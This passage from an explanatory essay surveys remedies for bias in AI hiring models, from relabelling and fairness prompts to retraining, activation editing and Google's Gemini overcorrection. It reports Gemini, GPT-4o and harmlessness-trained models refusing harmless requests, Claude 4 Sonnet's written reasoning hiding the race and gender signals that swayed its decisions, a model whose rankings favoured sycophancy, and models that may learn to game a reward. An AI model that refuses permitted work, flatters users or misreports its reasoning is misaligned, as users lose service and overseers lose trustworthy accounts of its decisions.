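A company that trains its own model can make it more accurate for group B by collecting more examples from that group, though each additional example helps less as the data grow. Suppose the error rate for each group is 5% plus 2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training cases from that group. With 10,000 cases from group A and 400 from group B, the error rates are 7% and 15%. Another 1,200 cases from group B would cut its error rate to 10% and narrow the gap from 8 points to 3. If the company added 1,200 cases from group A instead, that group's error rate would barely change and the gap would remain.

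Each fourfold increase in cases halves the part of the error that depends on sample size. Group B would need 6,400 cases to reach 7.5% and 10,000 to match group A. More records also narrowed a gap in Chen and colleagues' census study. In this example, however, no number of cases would bring either group's error below 5%. To get lower, the company would have to change something else, such as the information it collects about each applicant, the type of model or the labels.

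## Which remedies change what the model aims at, and do they work?

Voting, referral and extra data suit a model that already has the right target. If the target is wrong, someone has to change it. Developers can do this through the label, the written rule, the preferences they train on, or the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An employer that uses a commercial model can usually change only the prompt.

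### Choosing a better label

Changing the training label is a suitable remedy for a specification failure, like that of the model that copied the company's recruiters. The company could train on the results of work trials instead, as the health systems could have predicted illness rather than cost. But good labels are expensive, because the company has to give an applicant a trial to learn whether its recruiters were wrong about them.

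*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitutes. Developers give some records more weight than others, based on assumptions about how the labels went wrong, or adjust the training for errors that are more common in one group. The paper also cites a finding that when labels are biased, giving a model more information about people can make it worse at predicting the real outcome, even when that information helps it predict the label.

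Suppose the model in the original screening example is given only evidence of ability. It advances all 480 able applicants, but the recruiters would have rejected 60 of them, all in group B. The company then adds details, such as postcodes, from which the model can predict whom the recruiters would reject. The model now matches their decisions perfectly, so it rejects those 60 able applicants.

### Rewriting the rule

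The makers of a language model can also revise the document that sets out how it should behave. This is appropriate when a rule is vague or incomplete. For instance, a rule to be helpful and avoid harm leaves open how much helpfulness to give up for a given gain in safety.

Gaebler and colleagues tried to make such principles exact. They used a Claude model to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 separate behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and worked with 89 of them. A model scores each answer on every behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

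reward = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₈₉*s*₈₉

Each *s* is the score for a behaviour, and each *w* is the weight on that behaviour. To find starting weights, the researchers had three open models rank answers using the constitution, then fitted the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. They could then change a weight, pick the highest-scoring of several candidate answers to each prompt, and train the model on those answers.

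When the researchers raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument, all three models moved to the right, even on political topics left out of the training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the answers both more helpful and more harmful.

The fitted weights also showed a fault that rewording the constitution would not have fixed. The constitution clearly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but one of the three models, Gemma 3, had a positive fitted weight on it, meaning its rankings had favoured sycophancy. A penalty on sycophancy made all three models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This experiment did not concern social groups, but prejudice could enter a reward in the same way.

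### Telling the model to be fair

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort, and it suits a model that would follow the right rule if told it. Early results were promising. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested such instructions on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, using short invented cases about matters such as jobs and credit. The best instructions greatly reduced the differences between groups, and the model's decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with its original ones.

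*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reproduced this success and then made the task more like real hiring. Its prompts asked models whether to interview candidates whose names suggested different races and genders, and each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. In the simple version, the open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by no more than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates or women.

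The gap in the three commercial models disappeared when they had to reason before deciding, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.) Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, yet race and gender never appeared in its written reasoning.

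Realistic detail may have created these preferences, or it may have made decisions close enough to reveal existing ones. If a name adds 0.4 to the log-odds of an interview, it raises a 50% chance to 60% but a 98% chance only to 98.7%, so a simple test in which nearly everyone gets an interview could miss the effect. But detail does not always reveal bias. Roy and colleagues gave four newer models full job descriptions, which Karvonen and Marks mostly left out, and found little or no bias by name.

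*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* compares telling models to ignore gender with a blunter remedy, removing the candidate's name. Five models scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female first names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than the same résumés with male names. The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The estimated gap shrank by only 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.07 to an increase of 0.02, so the instruction may have removed up to two fifths of the gap or none of it.

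Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap, but the design guaranteed that because the male and female versions became the same text. Any remaining difference was noise. About 17% of the identical pairs still received different scores, although the models ran at temperature zero. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy marker replaced the name, so the researchers had to exclude it from this comparison.

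Real applications contain other clues to a person's group. Karvonen and Marks took names off résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Open models then favoured candidates from two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

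### What a failed instruction shows

When a clear instruction leaves behaviour unchanged, the cause lies at least partly in the model's training. The Japanese prompt stated exactly which inference it forbade, but the models' scores still varied with the name. In Wang and Song's test, adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex did not close the gap for women. In such cases, an employer can stop rewriting the prompt and look for another remedy or another model.

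This reasoning holds only if the instruction was clear and nothing else in the prompt competed with it. The Japanese study tried only one wording, while Karvonen and Marks tried four. Meta's description of its culture also praises diversity, which a model might take as a competing request to favour some groups. Karvonen and Marks deleted that language, and gaps of similar size remained.

An instruction that works is harder to interpret than one that fails, because it may have supplied a missing rule or may have countered a learned preference only in the kind of case the auditor tested. The models that passed the simple test and failed the realistic one had the same instructions in both.

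### Retraining on corrected preferences

If training rewarded the wrong thing, the developer can correct the rewards and train again. One simple method swaps group words in the training examples, so that the model trains on the same case with "he" and with "she". Other methods use newly collected preferences between answers. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) lists the drawbacks of retraining: it requires access to the model's weights, it can occupy several processors for days even for a 7-billion-parameter model, and training for harmlessness can leave a model refusing innocent requests.

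Ordinary post-training, which turns a model that merely continues text into a helpful assistant, can itself increase group differences. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten pairs of models with the same architecture, one with post-training and one without. Their estimates imply the following hiring rates relative to otherwise identical candidates:

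| Candidates | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 3% higher | 13% higher |
| Black, compared with White | 2% higher | 10% higher |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 3% lower | 8% lower |

Part of this growth may be a side effect of greater competence. The original models hardly responded to anything in the profiles, and post-training increased the weight they gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew more, by about 400%. But a general increase in responsiveness does not explain why disabled candidates lose while the others gain. Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for a cause in Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. Its safety data had 34% fewer examples advocating equality for disabled people than examples advocating gender equality, and 40% fewer than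 examples advocating racial equality. This shortage is a plausible cause, but evidence from a single model family cannot establish it.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, produced the effect deliberately. They started with a small model tuned only on conversations that never mention people, then trained it to give answers that a reward model scored as helpful. The answers improved, but they differed more with the race or gender in the prompt. The reward model was partly responsible, because it gave higher scores to different answers for different groups, and the language model learned to supply them. It also gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person, but, as with the dialect scores, a fixed bonus of this kind would not affect training.

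Their most successful remedy scores the answers for both groups under the same prompt. Suppose answers about a female patient average 6 points, and answers about an otherwise identical male patient average 7. The extra point may reflect better answers or a tendency to score answers higher when the prompt is about a man. To find out which, the method changes the male words in the man's answers to female ones and scores those answers under the woman's prompt. If they now average 6, the two sets are equally good. If they still average 7, the woman was getting worse answers, and the method adjusts the rewards to close the gap.

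This remedy and three others slowed the growth of group bias, but none prevented it. One of the other three trained the model to predict the same next word for both groups. The model then did well on multiple-choice tests of bias, but it inserted needless remarks about race or gender in longer answers. An audit of yes-or-no decisions would have missed these remarks.

A developer can also limit what a reward model can learn from biased preferences. Gaebler and colleagues had models recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They then corrupted the preference data by switching some choices that went against the stereotype to match it. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the language models trained with them, and it spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. When the reward model was limited to a weighted list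 of behaviours, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed.

The list has an item for treating comparable people differently, but none that records which group benefits, so the fitted weights cannot directly reward steering women towards nursing. They could still reward it indirectly if the prejudice correlated with something on the list, such as tone. The researchers also planted this bias themselves and chose among fixed sets of answers. Continued training against the same reward might teach the model ways around it.

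### Editing activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove group information while the model was running. This leaves the learned rule in place but takes away an input the rule needs. It suits a model that penalises or favours people because of their apparent group, whether that preference came from bad rewards or a learning failure.

At each layer of the model, they averaged the activations for texts suggesting Black people and for texts suggesting White people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction **u** that tracks race. They then moved every activation **v** to the midpoint *b* between the groups along that direction:

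**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

For example, if texts about one group average 6 along the direction and texts about the other average 2, the midpoint is 4. A résumé at 5.5 and another at 2.5 both move to 4, and everything unrelated to that direction stays as it was. The researchers did the same for gender. Setting the value to zero would have been simpler, but in early trials it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

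Although the researchers found the directions in short synthetic cases, the edit also worked on real résumés with realistic company details. Gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the preference for candidates from historically Black colleges, which suggests that race did play a part there. The cost to general ability, measured by the percentage of correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test called MMLU, varied by model:

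| Model | Before editing | After editing | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 3.7 |

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. The evidence covers only four open models, two racial groups and two genders. Users of commercial models also cannot normally edit activations.

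More thorough removal tends to reduce accuracy more. In an experiment on Llama-2-7B, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that the strongest method cut how often a fresh classifier could recover a person's original gender from 78.1% to 63.3%, but also lowered accuracy at identifying the person's profession by 6.7 points. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) found that removing 50 internal directions narrowed group gaps most, but removing 24 often gave a better balance with accuracy. Equal outcomes do not prove that the removal is complete. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that internal signals that influence hiring differed between groups even where the models' decisions did not directly show a difference.

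Removal can also be the wrong approach. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Post-training made the largest model reject openly racist statements but raised the share of pairings that linked "black" with something bad from 64% to 91%. Internally, post-trained models treated the two words as colours. The researchers made a smaller model more aware of race by replacing its activations for these words with ones from a text that was plainly about race, and this reduced the share from 97% to 71%.

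This contradicts the hiring result less directly than it seems to. If a model takes "black" to be a colour, linking it with guilt may be weak evidence of how the model treats people. When names replaced the two words, the share was only 38.5%. In the hiring tests, names or colleges already signalled the candidate's group, and the preference depended on the model using that information.

Editing out the model's information about group membership would not change a rule that never refers to the group. The model that selects for unbroken employment would still reject able people with career gaps, most of them from group B.

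### Overcorrection at Google

A remedy can also replace one wrong target with another. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini app's ability to generate pictures of people, three weeks after launch, because it had produced historically absurd images, including racially diverse Nazis. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users all over the world might ask for a picture of football players or of someone walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

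In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" and promised changes to guidelines, launch procedures and testing.

Raghavan's account of the images points to a specification failure. Aiming for variety suits a request for football players, but a request for a particular historical setting needs an exception, which the tuning apparently left out. The excessive caution is harder to classify, because Raghavan does not say whether the training examples rewarded it or the model generalised too far from sensible ones.

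Newer models' preference for Black and female names may be another overcorrection, as Gao and colleagues suggested. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* treats similar preferences as a sign of "over-alignment". But whether these preferences are errors depends on whether a model should ignore group membership.

### Should a model ignore group membership?

One side holds that it should, at least when choosing between people. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* treats a hiring screen as a measuring instrument. Each of a candidate's attributes is either relevant to the job or irrelevant. A valid screen prefers a candidate who has all of another's relevant attributes plus at least one more, and favours neither when their relevant attributes are the same. Race and gender are irrelevant to most jobs, so favouring a Black candidate over an equally qualified White one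 is the same kind of error as the reverse. An auditor can use a paired audit to check whether a screen meets this standard.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They argue that research on fair models has confused two meanings of "discriminate", to tell groups apart and to treat them unjustly. In the United States, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that ignores groups gets these cases wrong. They also argue that ignoring groups means ignoring past discrimination, which makes it easier to blame present inequalities on innate differences instead of unfair starting points.

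One study tested models on 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. Anti-bias instructions usually made models worse at recognising real differences. One model correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but denied it after being told to be fair.

Such a change can improve a model's score on ordinary bias tests. Suppose a model recognises a difference in 600 of 1,000 questions where one exists, and invents one in 200 of 1,000 where none does. After a fairness instruction, these figures fall to 300 and 50. On a test with only equal-treatment questions, the model's score would rise from 80% to 95%, although it now misses 70% of the real differences. Wang, Phan and colleagues also tried prompts that encouraged models to notice differences, but these prompts made the models draw distinctions where they should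 not.

The two sides are closer on many cases than their slogans suggest. A synagogue director's religion is arguably relevant to the job, so a hiring screen that considers it would satisfy both. They disagree about whether past exclusion is itself a reason to prefer someone. Wang, Phan and colleagues include questions about affirmative action, but label these as value judgements and let users with other values leave them out.

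Disability further complicates equal treatment. Wang, Shen and Thaler point out that norms against race and sex discrimination centre on treating people the same, whereas US disability law also requires reasonable accommodation. If a blind applicant asks how to prepare for an employer's online test, a useful answer would mention screen readers, advice that a sighted applicant would not need. An audit that required identical answers would count the accommodation as bias.

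Demir and colleagues tried to build the distinction into training. With help from subject experts, they wrote a policy for labelling pairs of prompts by whether the answers should be the same, should differ, or could reasonably do either. When they applied their remedy only to pairs whose answers should be the same, the answers that should differ did not get worse. They acknowledge that the labels depend on contestable judgements about when a person's group should matter, so they decided not to publish their scoring rules.
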